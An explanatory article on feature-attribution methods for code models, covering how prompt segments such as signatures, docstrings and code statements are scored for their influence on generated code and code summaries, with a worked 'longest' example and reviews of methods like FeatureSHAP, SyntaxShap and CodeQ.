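# Explaining code models by attributing generated code and code summaries to parts of the prompt

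## What it means to explain generated code by its prompt

A code model is a language model that writes programs from a description or describes existing programs in prose. The text it receives is the prompt. A programmer who gets a function from such a model may want to know what in the prompt produced it, such as a sentence of the description or the function's name. Feature attribution methods divide the prompt into parts and give each part an attribution score, a number for how much that part contributed to a given output.

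The practical reason to explain generated code by its prompt is mostly trust. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who must either accept the model's suggestion blindly or check all of it and lose some of the time the model was supposed to save. Attribution scores for the prompt might show the developer which parts of the request to recheck.

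### How a code model writes

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Most models write from left to right, one token at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the output, then the probability of the whole output is

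$$P(\text{output}) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and all the output tokens before it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, draws attention to an awkward consequence: each generated token is an output at the moment the model writes it and an input at every later step. (Diffusion language models are an exception to left-to-right writing. They start from a rough or blank sequence and refine all of it over many rounds.)

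Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. It is fast and simple, but the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it can miss the most likely sequence overall, because a less likely token now sometimes leads to a much more likely continuation. The main alternative is sampling, which picks a token at random according to the probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and a temperature of zero is equivalent to greedy decoding.

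Greedy decoding matters for attribution because many methods compare outputs. If a model gives different code on every run, deleting a sentence from the prompt may not be what changed its output. Vitale and colleagues therefore used greedy decoding throughout, though they think it only partly prevents run-to-run variation.

### Two tasks and a running example

Code generation is the task of writing executable code from a natural-language description. In code summarisation, the model instead receives code and writes a code summary, a short prose description of what the code does.

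A typical prompt for code generation contains a signature and a docstring. The signature is the line that gives a function's name, its parameters and sometimes their types. The docstring is a prose description inside the function, which serves as the instruction in the prompt. Some prompts also include import lines, worked examples or tests. In BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, the description covers expected behaviour, inputs, outputs and sometimes error handling, according to *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026). A prompt for summarisation can be much simpler. The review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) describes the basic form as a generic instruction to summarise, followed by the code. Some prompts add a few example pairs of code and summary, or material retrieved from elsewhere.

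Here is a small generation prompt:

```python
def longest(strings):
    """Return the longest string in the list.
    If several strings tie, return the first of them.
    If the list is empty, return None."""
```

It has four prompt segments, meaning parts that each receive one score. They are the signature, the summary sentence (the sentence that says what the function does overall), a rule for ties and a rule for empty lists. A model might complete the function like this:

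```python
    if not strings:
        return None
    return max(strings, key=len)
```

For the reverse task, the prompt would contain an instruction, the signature and these three lines of code, but not the docstring. A model might reply, "Returns the longest string in a list, or None if the list is empty." This summary leaves out ties because no line of the code mentions them.

The example is simplified from a problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested Codex, an OpenAI model with extra training on public code from GitHub. The original problem also has type annotations and three worked examples. The paper prints eight solutions that Codex sampled at a temperature of 0.8, of which three are correct. One wrong solution sorts the strings by length and returns the last, so in a tie it gives the last string instead of the first.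 Another sorts them alphabetically, regardless of length. The other three wrong solutions crash on an empty list. A developer who got one of those three might well ask whether the sentence about empty lists influenced the code at all.

It can also be unclear which parts of the prompt a model used to write a code summary. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Codex to write docstrings from code, and they graded the results by hand because no automatic test existed. About a fifth of the docstrings were correct. One common failure was to rely too heavily on the function's name and describe a problem unrelated to the code. A name like `longest` is nearly a summary in itself, so a correct summary of that function is weak evidence that the model used the body. Attribution scores for the statements in the body could be better evidence.

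### Choosing what to explain

Some attribution methods delete parts of the prompt and measure how the output changes. Others compute scores from the model's attention weights, gradients or token probabilities. Both require first choosing an explanation target, the part of the output that the scores are meant to explain. The target may be one token, a span or the whole function.

The token `None` in the generated code can be attributed to all the preceding tokens or only to the prompt. In the first case, a good part of the score may go to `if not strings: return`, which the model has just written, because `None` very naturally follows it. In the second case, the obvious candidate is the sentence about empty lists. Both attributions can be correct, but an analyst who confuses them sees high scores on the model's own earlier tokens and concludes that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen calls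 this mistake the "self-attribution fallacy".

Nguyen measured how large this effect can be on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, using 120 factual questions and a gradient-based method. When every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. The answers were at most 16 tokens long. A generated function is usually longer, so the model's own text could receive a larger share. The remedy is to keep the generated text in the model's input but assign scores only to the prompt.

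The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) shows outputs for this same `longest` task in which the model restates the rules in prose before writing the function. When it starts writing the code, its input contains both the docstring and its own paraphrase of it, so a method that scores every token could attribute the code to the paraphrase.

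Even when the whole function is the target and only the prompt can receive attribution, there are two things to measure after deleting a segment: how probable the original function still is, and how much a newly generated function differs from it. Nguyen treats these as separate questions, and their answers can differ. Deleting the tie rule might make the original code somewhat less probable while leaving each of its tokens the most likely choice. Greedy regeneration would then reproduce the original function and show no effect, despite the drop in probability.

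### Faithfulness, agreement and usefulness

Suppose a method has scored the four segments of the `longest` prompt. The scores can be judged on faithfulness, developer agreement, and usefulness, which studies often mix up. Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model's output depends on. Developer agreement is how well the highly scored parts match the parts programmers mark or look at without having seen the scores. Usefulness is whether developers work better with the scores than without them, for instance by catching more faulty code.

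Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping faithfulness separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a model's input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. Yet the highlights carry no information about which words the model used, so an explanation that helps users is not necessarily faithful.

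Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. That leaves indirect tests, such as erasing the highly scored parts and checking whether the output changes. These tests make different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

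The survey by Vitale and colleagues shows how easily faithfulness can be confused with agreement. They showed 37 participants prompts with highlighted segments and asked whether the most intensely highlighted parts were also the most important for the output. They report the answers as ratings of faithfulness. But the participants could not see what the output depended on, so they could only compare the highlights with their own opinion. The ratings measure a weak form of agreement, because people tend to go along with an answer they have already been shown.

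Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers When Generating Code?*, measured something closer to developer agreement as defined here. They compared scores computed for six models with the words that two programmers had marked as essential in 1,138 task descriptions. A low match in such a study may mean that the model depends on different words than the programmers would, or that the attribution method misreports what the model depends on, and the match alone doesn't show which.

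A faithful score can still surprise a developer. Suppose deleting the tie rule from the `longest` prompt never changes the code the model writes under greedy decoding, whichever other segments are present. A method based on regeneration gives the tie rule a score of zero, which is faithful because the code did not depend on that sentence. A programmer would probably have marked the rule as essential. Kou and colleagues' two programmers even counted adjectives such as "first" among their types of keyword. The code follows the rule even when the prompt omits it, because Python's built-in function `max` returns the first item it meets when several are equally large, as the Python Tutorial explains.

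The empty-list rule is different because it takes extra code. `max` raises an error on an empty list, so the function needs a check at the top. The sentence about empty lists is the most likely reason the model added that check, and here the score would probably match the programmer's judgment.

Suppose the model had instead written the faulty version that sorts by length and returns the last string. Deleting the tie rule might again change nothing and give a score of zero, but this time the code has a bug. Vitale and colleagues note that a near-zero score can mean either that the requirement failed to influence the code or that the code would have met it anyway. The score does not distinguish these cases, so the developer still has to call `longest(['a', 'b'])` and see which letter it returns.

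### Where the test prompts come from

Researchers usually take their prompts from public benchmarks, most often one of four. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a signature, a docstring, a reference solution and tests. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which Austin, Odena and colleagues introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), has 974 short Python tasks from crowdworkers, usually a one-sentence description with three tests. BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that draw on 139 software libraries. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes its two versions, one with structured docstrings and one with shorter plain-language instructions. Husain, Wu and colleagues built CodeSearchNet for code search and presented it in *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (2019).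 It has about 6 million functions in six programming languages, about 2 million of them with documentation, and others later reused the pairs of code and documentation for summarisation.

An attribution study needs only a benchmark's prompts. Vitale and colleagues did not run BigCodeBench's tests, since a method can explain an output whether or not the output is correct. Most of the prompts are short. Kou and colleagues counted an average of 29.6 words per task description across HumanEval and MBPP.

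## Why code is harder to explain than prose

A classifier that labels film reviews gives one answer per review, so it is fairly clear what an attribution score should explain. A code model writes a whole function, and even a short function takes dozens of separate predictions, so it is less clear what the score should explain. Models that write prose have the same problem, but code's strict grammar and exact behaviour create other difficulties that are either unique to code or worse than in prose.

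### A long output needs a chosen target

Nguyen argues that a score for generated text has no clear meaning until the analyst has settled five things, which together make up an "attribution contract":

- the quantity to explain, such as a token's probability or its logarithm
- what stays fixed, meaning text that remains in the model's input but that the method neither alters nor scores
- the output to explain
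- the process that produced the output, such as left-to-right writing or diffusion
- the features that can receive a score

For models that write from left to right, Nguyen distinguishes three settings. Applied to the `longest` function, they ask different questions:

| Setting | Output explained | What can receive a score | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | One token | Prompt and earlier output | What made `None` likely after `return`? |
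| Prompt-conditioned | One token | Prompt only | Given the code so far, which part of the prompt made `None` likely? |
| Span-level | Whole function | Prompt only | Which part of the prompt made this function likely? |

In these terms, the self-attribution fallacy means reading local next-token scores as an answer to one of the prompt questions. Nguyen gives the example of a false statement in a summary. Someone who went by the local scores would look for the fault in the model's own decoding, while prompt-conditioned scores would direct them to a passage in the source document. (Diffusion models have settings of their own. The target can be a half-finished text, for example, or the scores can go to rounds of refinement instead of words.)

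The span-level setting uses the log probability of the whole output, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. In code, many of these terms probably depend little on the docstring. After `max(strings, key=len`, for example, a closing bracket is nearly certain whatever the docstring asks for. A score for the whole function may therefore depend mainly on a few tokens that had plausible alternatives.

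In Nguyen's measurements on OLMoE-1B-7B, these choices changed the ranking of the prompt tokens as well as the totals. The rankings obtained with and without the model's own earlier tokens had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the same order, and on average they shared just over half of their top five tokens. So an analyst cannot compute scores for everything and then ignore those on the generated text. The ranking also depended on which quantity was explained. Nguyen compared explanations of the same token's probability, the logarithm of that probability, and its logit, the raw number from which the model computes the probability. The correlations between the resulting rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62.

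An attribution method can also hold something inside the model fixed. Nguyen uses Integrated Gradients, which moves the input gradually from a blank one to the real one and adds up the effects on the output. In theory the scores sum to the total change in the output. On OLMoE the median gap between the two was 47% with 200 steps, largely because this model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks and the selection kept changing along the way. Freezing the selection cut the gap to 17%. On Steerling-8B, a diffusion model without this problem, the gap generally shrank as Nguyen added steps. Despite the large gap on OLMoE, its rankings beat random ones for 91% of tokens in a deletion test, and the size of the gap was only weakly related to how well the rankings did.

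All of this evidence comes from one attribution method applied to short factual answers, not code. For code, Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, studied attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens. In the five code models they examined, the share of attention on the prompt fell as the generated code grew. *LaPA²* (2025) reports the same pattern in prose models, where attention to a controlling prefix falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text. This is partly arithmetic, since the weights at each step add up to one and have to cover more tokens as the text grows.

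Falling attention does not by itself show that the prompt matters less. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment that boosted attention to the prompt to cancel the dilution. In trained models the correction overshot and the prompt's influence grew with length, which suggests that the attention a prompt receives is different from the information it supplies. Tian and Zhang have some evidence that restoring the prompt's influence helps with code. They amplified the difference between the model's predictions with the prompt visible and with it masked, and the share of HumanEval tasks that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved rose from 75.6% to 88.5%. However, they applied this method only to tasks where the first attempt had failed the tests, so the model effectively got a second try. Without test cases, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 points.

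### The prompt repeats itself

In the `longest` prompt, the function's name, the parameter name `strings` and the summary sentence overlap heavily. If a researcher deletes the summary sentence, the model can probably still write the function from the signature. If the researcher renames the function `foo` instead, the summary sentence is enough. Each change alone has little effect, so both segments get low scores. But if the researcher makes both changes, the model would lack the information it needs, because the rules for ties and empty lists don't mention length. Methods based on Shapley values reduce this problem by trying many combinations of segments.

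*Less is More* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models can write code from a function's signature without its docstring. The study tested five open models with 1.3 to 9.4 billion parameters. They solved 57% to 77% of HumanEval with the full prompt, and still solved 21% to 31% with the docstring removed. On a hard subset of BigCodeBench, where every function has an uninformative name, they solved almost none of the problems without the docstring. Replacing the function's name with `foo` while keeping a shortened docstring lowered the average on HumanEval from 66% to 60%.

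A name may also work by prompting the model to recall a memorised solution. HumanEval is old and public, and *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found 8% to 18% of it in training datasets. The study covers ten models, from CodeLlama-7B to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. One of its HumanEval prompts asks for a function `intersperse` that inserts a number between every two consecutive elements of a list. Akli and colleagues cut the words "between every two consecutive elements", but the requirement is still clear from the worked example, which turns `[1, 2, 3]` and `4` into `[1, 4, 2, 4, 3]`.

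Most HumanEval prompts gave less protection than this one. Removing a single constraint lowered the share of solved problems by 11.8 points on average. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems with long descriptions, separate constraints and several samples, the same kind of deletion lowered it by only 0.9 points. Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, but their counts for individual problems suggest weaker protection. The deletions broke about 20% of the previously correct HumanEval solutions and about 15% of the previously correct LiveCodeBench ones. The LiveCodeBench average barely moved because, while about 39 solutions per model stopped passing, about 29 others started to pass. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so redundancy is not the only possible explanation.

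Removing part of a prompt can repair the generated code, so a high attribution score does not always mean that the part helped. One LiveCodeBench problem has a line giving the maximum road length as 10⁹. A model used a wrong formula when the prompt included that line and found the right one when it did not. An attribution method could correctly give the line a high score, but a developer would be mistaken to take that score as a sign that the line had helped.

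Models also differ in which of two overlapping segments they rely on. Akli and colleagues first made the docstrings vague, then the names as well. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost 3.1 points from the docstring change and 9.1 from the name change, while StarCoder2-15B lost 11 points from the docstring change and almost none from the name change. Scores from one model are therefore a poor guide to another, even on the same prompt.

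Prose also has redundancy; a news report usually repeats its headline in the first paragraph. Code is unusual because a name can greatly affect the model's output without changing how the program runs. For example, Python runs the same code the same way whether a name in it is `longest` or `foo`.

### A program with a piece missing may not be a program

Many attribution methods delete something and watch what happens. In code summarisation, where the prompt contains the finished function, this quickly goes wrong. Deleting the line `if not strings:` leaves this:

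```python
def longest(strings):
        return None
    return max(strings, key=len)
```

A function might handle an empty list with an `if` line followed by `return None`. Deleting only the `if` line makes the indentation invalid, so Python rejects the function. Deleting only `return None` also fails, since an `if` needs a statement beneath it. Deleting both lines gives a valid function, but one that crashes on an empty list. Deletions are less likely to break a code-generation prompt, because removing a docstring sentence leaves the code around it intact, although removing the signature leaves the docstring without a function.

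A language model, unlike a parser, will still summarize the broken function, but that summary is hard to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a model extrapolates on inputs unlike its training data, so performance may drop because the input is strange and not because the missing part is important. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) draws the same distinction for programs, arguing that a changed program explains the model only if it resembles the training data, and otherwise tests the model's robustness.

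Prose has this difficulty in a milder form. A sentence with a missing word is usually still readable, and people often write such sentences. Some side effects of deletion occur in both code and prose. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) notes that removing words changes the number and position of the tokens, which can alter an explanation independently of any effect on the prediction.

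Each way around this problem has a drawback. Tian and Zhang replace the text with a mask token, which at least preserves the positions. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead. They further trained codeparrot-small, a code model with 110 million parameters, on inputs with randomly masked tokens so that partial programs would no longer be unfamiliar. The explanations then describe the retrained model, which may not depend on the same things as the original. Deleting whole statements or blocks instead of tokens avoids many syntax errors, but even a whole line can be too small a unit, as the `longest` function shows.

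### Text and behaviour come apart

Here is another correct body for `longest`:

```python
    best = None
    for s in strings:
        if best is None or len(s) > len(best):
            best = s
    return best
```

It shares few words with the version that calls `max`, but it returns the same result for any list of strings, including `None` for an empty list. Changing `>` to `>=` adds only one character, but it makes the function return the last of several tied strings instead of the first.

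The same thing happens in the prompt. Changing "first" to "last" in the tie rule leaves the docstring almost identical but makes the original code wrong. Yang and colleagues used a set of HumanEval problems modified in this way, each with one requirement inverted or replaced. The five models solved 53% to 64% of them with the full prompts but only 13% to 16% without docstrings, well below their results on HumanEval itself. Either the signature does not reveal the altered requirement or the models fall back on the solution to the original problem. In both cases, a few words of the docstring determine whether the code is right.

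This matters for any method that regenerates the code, because it needs a comparator to measure how similar the new output is to the original. A comparator based on wording would treat the switch from `max` to the loop as a large change and the switch from `>` to `>=` as a negligible one, although the second matters more to a developer. Running tests compares behaviour more directly, but only on the inputs the tests contain, so a test suite without a tie would pass both versions of the loop.

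Measuring the probability of the original output avoids the comparison. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) does this for models that turn building regulations into Python scripts. The method removes each word of a rule in turn and records how the model's confidence in one target script changes. The scores therefore depend on the exact text of that script. If removing a word made the model switch from the `max` version to the loop, the word would get a high score even though the code's behaviour had not changed.

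Paraphrase causes the same trouble in prose, and a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so the difference is one of degree. A reader can usually understand an essay despite a slightly wrong word, whereas a computer executes `>=` exactly as written. However, researchers can run code to check what changed, which they can't do with an essay.

### Tokens do not match names

Tokenizers split text by how often character sequences occur, not by grammar. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of a variable called `sortedLst`, which Llama 3 receives as `sorted`, `L` and `st`. An attribution method that scores tokens would score each fragment separately, and a high score on `L` would not help a programmer. Vitale and colleagues argue that when the score is spread over many small fragments of a prompt, developers cannot see which requirement it belongs to. They therefore group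 tokens into larger segments.

Tokens can also be too large. A closing bracket, a colon and a line break may form one token that covers both the end of a function's signature and the start of its body, and grouping tokens afterwards cannot divide its score between the two. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) measured how often punctuation in code falls inside a longer token. The rate was at least 50% for every tokeniser and programming language tested, except with Google's Gemma tokeniser, where it was 17%. Chinese and German words often fail to line up with tokens too. Better tokenisers have helped only a little so far. *LangMAP* (2026) adapts tokenisation to each language, which lowered the share of split identifiers by about one percentage point across eight tokenisers and nine programming languages.

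These divisions affect the output as well as the display of scores. Li and colleagues rewrote programs without changing what they do, for example by adding a space after a full stop or changing `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`. They gave both versions to nine models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, for bug fixing, summarisation and translation between languages. Among the inputs that a rewrite changed, about 9% of outputs went from correct to incorrect or the reverse after a change of naming style, and about 8% after a change of spacing. The effect was stronger when an identifier broke into different fragments. For DeepSeek-Coder-33B, naming changes flipped 10.8% of outputs when the fragments changed and 6.6% when they stayed the same. The splitting of identifiers therefore cannot be the whole cause, though even when the fragments stayed the same, the rewrites still changed the tokens, for instance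 by adding an underscore or a space.

In attribution, some of the effect of deleting any part of the prompt may be unrelated to what that part means. If adding a space can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, a small change in the result after deleting a statement is weak evidence that the statement mattered.

### When the output is a summary

In code summarisation, the input is code, so broken syntax and split identifiers become more of a problem, while the output is short prose. Redundancy remains a difficulty because the names and the body both indicate what a function is for.

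In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) separated these two sources by replacing the names in programs without changing the programs' behaviour. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised one program as a Minesweeper game. Without them, it described grid updates line by line and never mentioned the game. On a set of Python classes, the score for its summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, while DeepSeek V3's fell only from 87.7 to 76.7. On competition code, where most names are only a letter or two long, GPT-4o lost about three points. GPT-4o also judged all the summaries, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the contrast between the two kinds of code is large. A method that gives the name `longest` a high score and the body a low one may well be describing the model correctly.

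Judging a code summary is harder than judging generated code because a summary can't be run. "Returns the longest string in a list, or None if the list is empty" and "Finds the item with the most characters; an empty input gives None" are both acceptable but have few words in common. Changing "longest" to "shortest" in the first makes it wrong, though nearly every word is the same. Summaries of news articles raise the same problem. For code, Li and colleagues partly got around it by giving the summary back to the model, asking it to write the function again and running the tests. A test can then fail because the summary is bad or because the model made a mistake in rewriting the code.

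A summary can also mention a statement that is not in the code. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) reports that when the line `j += 1` was missing from a merge sort, GPT-4's summary still said that the program increments the index, as merge sort normally does. A programmer who read that summary beside the complete program would expect `j += 1` to get a high attribution score, but a faithful method would give it a low one, because the model makes the same claim without it.

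## Dividing the prompt into docstring, signature and code segments

The choice of segments limits what an attribution method can show about a prompt, because the method scores each segment as a whole. If the entire docstring of `longest` is one segment, the scores cannot show whether the model used the docstring's rule for empty lists. Making every token a segment spreads the rule's score over a dozen tokens.

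Some researchers divide the prompt into segments before scoring, so that the method adds or removes each segment as a whole. Others score individual tokens and then combine the scores within each segment. Dividing the prompt first takes much less computation for methods that try many combinations. Vitale and colleagues give the example of a 200-token prompt, which has 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations of tokens. If the same prompt is divided into eight segments, it has only 2⁸, or 256, combinations of segments.

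### Cutting the prompt before scoring

Vitale and colleagues' method, FeatureSHAP, estimates each segment's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the output over all orders in which the segments could be added. The segments must cover the whole prompt without overlapping, and each must keep the prompt's exact wording and make sense as a unit. Developers could supply any division that meets these conditions. For the experiments, the researchers built two automatic splitters, one for prose and one for code.

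The prose splitter is a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Its instructions include three worked examples and require a numbered list of exact substrings, with all spaces and line breaks intact. The software then joins the pieces in order and checks that they reproduce the original docstring exactly. This check catches paraphrases and omissions, but not cuts in the middle of a word.

In one worked example, the docstring of a function that searches JSON files is cut into nine pieces. Some cuts fall at the ends of sentences and others at commas. One piece is just the words "Note that:", which state no requirement. Cutting inside a sentence allows two requirements in it to receive separate scores, but deleting one then leaves a sentence fragment in the prompt.

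A language model may also split the same docstring differently on different runs. Vitale and colleagues ran the splitter ten times on each BigCodeBench prompt and recorded how often the most common division appeared. On average it appeared in 86% of runs, and for at least half of the prompts all ten runs gave the same division. In the worst case, the most common division appeared in only two of the ten runs. A developer who asked for two explanations of such a prompt would probably get scores for two different sets of segments.

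One of the researchers also divided 400 prompts by hand. To compare the two divisions, they took pairs of positions a fixed distance apart and checked whether the divisions agreed on whether each pair fell in the same segment. The splitter's division differed from the researcher's on about 12% of pairs, compared with 26% for a simple rule that cuts at full stops. So the splitter cuts roughly where one person would, although Vitale and colleagues note that another person might choose different but equally valid boundaries. They also acknowledge that the model being explained may rely on cues that don't follow these boundaries.

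The code splitter needs no language model. It uses Tree-Sitter, a parser that turns code into a tree of grammatical parts. The splitter finds where the function's declaration begins and where each top-level statement in the body begins, and it cuts at those points. The short version of `longest` becomes three segments:

- `def longest(strings):`
- `if not strings:` together with the `return None` beneath it
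- `return max(strings, key=len)`

The splitter treats an `if` and the lines beneath it as one statement, which avoids the broken indentation that comes from deleting single lines. But deleting the function declaration still leaves code that Python rejects.

Top-level statements can be large. In the version of `longest` with a loop, the whole loop is one segment, so the `>` that decides ties has no score of its own. If a programmer put the whole body inside a `try` statement, the function would have only two segments, the declaration and everything else. How detailed the explanation is therefore depends partly on the programmer's style.

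For prose, sentence grammar can also guide which words to test together. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses a dependency tree, in which each word sits below the word it modifies. In "Return the longest string", the top word is "Return", with "string" below it and "the" and "longest" below "string". An ordinary Shapley calculation would add "longest" to all eight combinations of the other three words. SyntaxShap allows a word in a combination only if every word on the levels above is also included. That leaves four combinations: no words, "Return", "Return string" and "Return the string".

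SyntaxShap's formula gives each word its own score, although Vitale and colleagues describe the method as treating a phrase such as "descending order" as a single unit. The formula uses the syntax tree only to restrict which combinations of words it considers. Because of this restriction, the words' scores no longer add up to the total effect on the output.

Amara and colleagues tested SyntaxShap by keeping the higher-scoring half of the words in a sentence and measuring how much the model's probabilities for its ten likeliest next tokens changed. The smaller the change, the better the method picked out the words the model depended on. With Mistral 7B, SyntaxShap did better than ordinary sampled Shapley values on all three collections of sentences (0.64 against 0.79 on one of them). With the much smaller GPT-2, it did worse on all three (0.35 against 0.28 on the same collection). The benefit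 of following grammar seems to depend on the model.

SyntaxShap would be hard to apply to a code model's prompt. It explains only the next token after a single English sentence, and its tests excluded sentences with punctuation or more than 15 tokens. A docstring usually has several sentences, and Amara and colleagues warn that giving each sentence its own syntax tree could lose the connections between them. Program statements also do not follow English grammar.

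### Grouping token scores afterwards

Khati and colleagues' method, CodeQ, finds a rationale for each generated token, which is a small set of input tokens that is enough to preserve the model's prediction. It then sorts those input tokens into categories. For code, the categories come from the Tree-Sitter parser and include conditionals, loops, operators and punctuation. For prose, they are parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. Each category belongs to a broader group. For example, an `if` token is a conditional, and conditionals are in the "semantic" group, while punctuation is in the "non-semantic" group.

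Unlike FeatureSHAP's segments, these categories collect tokens from all over the prompt. In the `longest` docstring, "string" and "list" are nouns wherever they appear, so one cannot tell from a high score for nouns whether the summary sentence or the rule for empty lists mattered. Khati and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping discards the tokens' positions, but it makes different prompts comparable. Every Python function has punctuation, for example, while only one prompt has this tie rule. The researchers could therefore pool results from 12,000 generated sequences.

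For Java, CodeQ also has a division closer to FeatureSHAP's segments. The task is to write a test for one method, called the focal method, and the prompt contains that method and some of the class around it. CodeQ divides this context into the class name, the focal method, the signatures of constructors and other methods, and the public fields, which are variables belonging to the class. The prompt omits the bodies of the other methods.

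With this kind of grouping, the ranking can depend on how the analyst combines the token scores. Khati and colleagues applied CodeQ to 1,000 tests written by BART-large, a 400-million-parameter model. The fields had the lowest average influence of any part of the context, 0.006 compared with 0.5 for the focal method, but they also had the largest number of influential tokens, about 11,000. CodeQ lets the user choose between averages, maximums and other summaries, so analysts need to state which one they used.

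### Whether lower entropy makes the categories meaningful

Khati and colleagues argue that CodeQ's categories capture real patterns in the model's behaviour because grouping the tokens lowers their entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If item $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the total, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

It is zero when one item makes up everything and highest when all items are equally common. The researchers calculated the entropy of the influential tokens for codeparrot-small, before and after grouping, with four kinds of prompt:

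| Prompt contents | Tokens (bits) | Categories (bits) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and part of the body | 18.18 | 9.74 | 46.4% |
| Docstring, signature and body | 20.83 | 9.95 | 52.2% |
| Docstring and signature | 20.89 | 9.98 | 52.2% |
| Docstring only | 19.82 | 9.93 | 49.9% |

They take this fall in entropy as evidence that the grouping extracts a structured signal from noisy token data. But merging items can never raise entropy, whatever the categories are. If the influential tokens are `if`, `for`, `(` and `)`, each making up a quarter of the total, their entropy is 2 bits. Sorting them into keywords and brackets gives two equally common categories and an entropy of 1 bit. Pairing `if` with `(` and `for` with `)` also gives 1 bit, although it makes no sense as a classification. Putting all four into a single category gives 0 bits, the largest possible fall, even though that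 grouping provides no information about the model.

A fall of about half is therefore weak evidence that the categories are meaningful. A comparison with random categories of similar sizes would have been more informative. If CodeQ's categories had much lower entropy than the random ones, that would at least show that the influential tokens were concentrated in a few kinds of syntax.

The entropy figures are also hard to reconcile with the number of categories. Khati and colleagues list 30 categories in their results, and a distribution over 30 items can have an entropy of at most $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits. An entropy of 9.9 bits requires more than 900 items, so they must have calculated it over something finer than the 30 categories.

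The paper also reports that grouping strengthens the signal about sixfold, from a median probability below 0.012 for tokens to around 0.06 to 0.07 for most programming categories. However, it describes each category's figure as the median probability of the tokens in that category. Sorting the same numbers into groups cannot raise the median of nearly every group so far above the overall median. The two figures must therefore come from different sets of numbers, so the increase is not evidence for the categories either.

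The categories are still useful because a programmer can make more sense of "conditionals" than of a long list of token fragments. Khati and colleagues acknowledge that other categories are possible and could change the results.

### How the boundaries change the scores

Two reasonable divisions of the same prompt can produce different rankings even when every score is correct. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the `longest` prompt has a total effect of 1. The information that the function should choose by length accounts for 0.6, and either the signature or the summary sentence can supply it. The rule for empty lists accounts for the other 0.4, and the tie rule has no effect.

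One division simply follows the text and has four segments. Another separates the main task from the special cases, much like the "core logic" and "edge-case rules" that Vitale and colleagues imagine a developer choosing. There is also a statistical argument for the second division. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, suggest grouping inputs either by their meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other, and the signature and summary sentence largely repeat each other. The Shapley values are:

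| Division | Segment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| By text | Signature | 0.3 |
| By text | Summary sentence | 0.3 |
| By text | Tie rule | 0 |
| By text | Empty-list rule | 0.4 |
| By purpose | Main task (signature and summary sentence) | 0.6 |
| By purpose | Special cases (both rules) | 0.4 |

Dividing the prompt by text ranks the empty-list rule first, but dividing it by purpose puts the rule in the lower-ranked segment. The signature and the summary sentence split the credit for the same information, so each ranks below the rule, but together they rank above it. A developer who saw only one ranking could misjudge what the model relied on most.

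In this example, grouping segments before or after scoring gives the same result, because the separate scores add up to the scores of the larger segments. The results can differ for other prompts. For example, the word "longest" might appear once in the signature and twice in the docstring, with any one occurrence being enough for the model to write the right code. Whichever occurrence comes first in an order then gets all the credit. If each occurrence is a separate segment, each comes first in a third of the orders, so the docstring's two occurrences have a combined score of 2/3. If the docstring is a single segment, it comes before the signature in half of the orders, so its score is 1/2.

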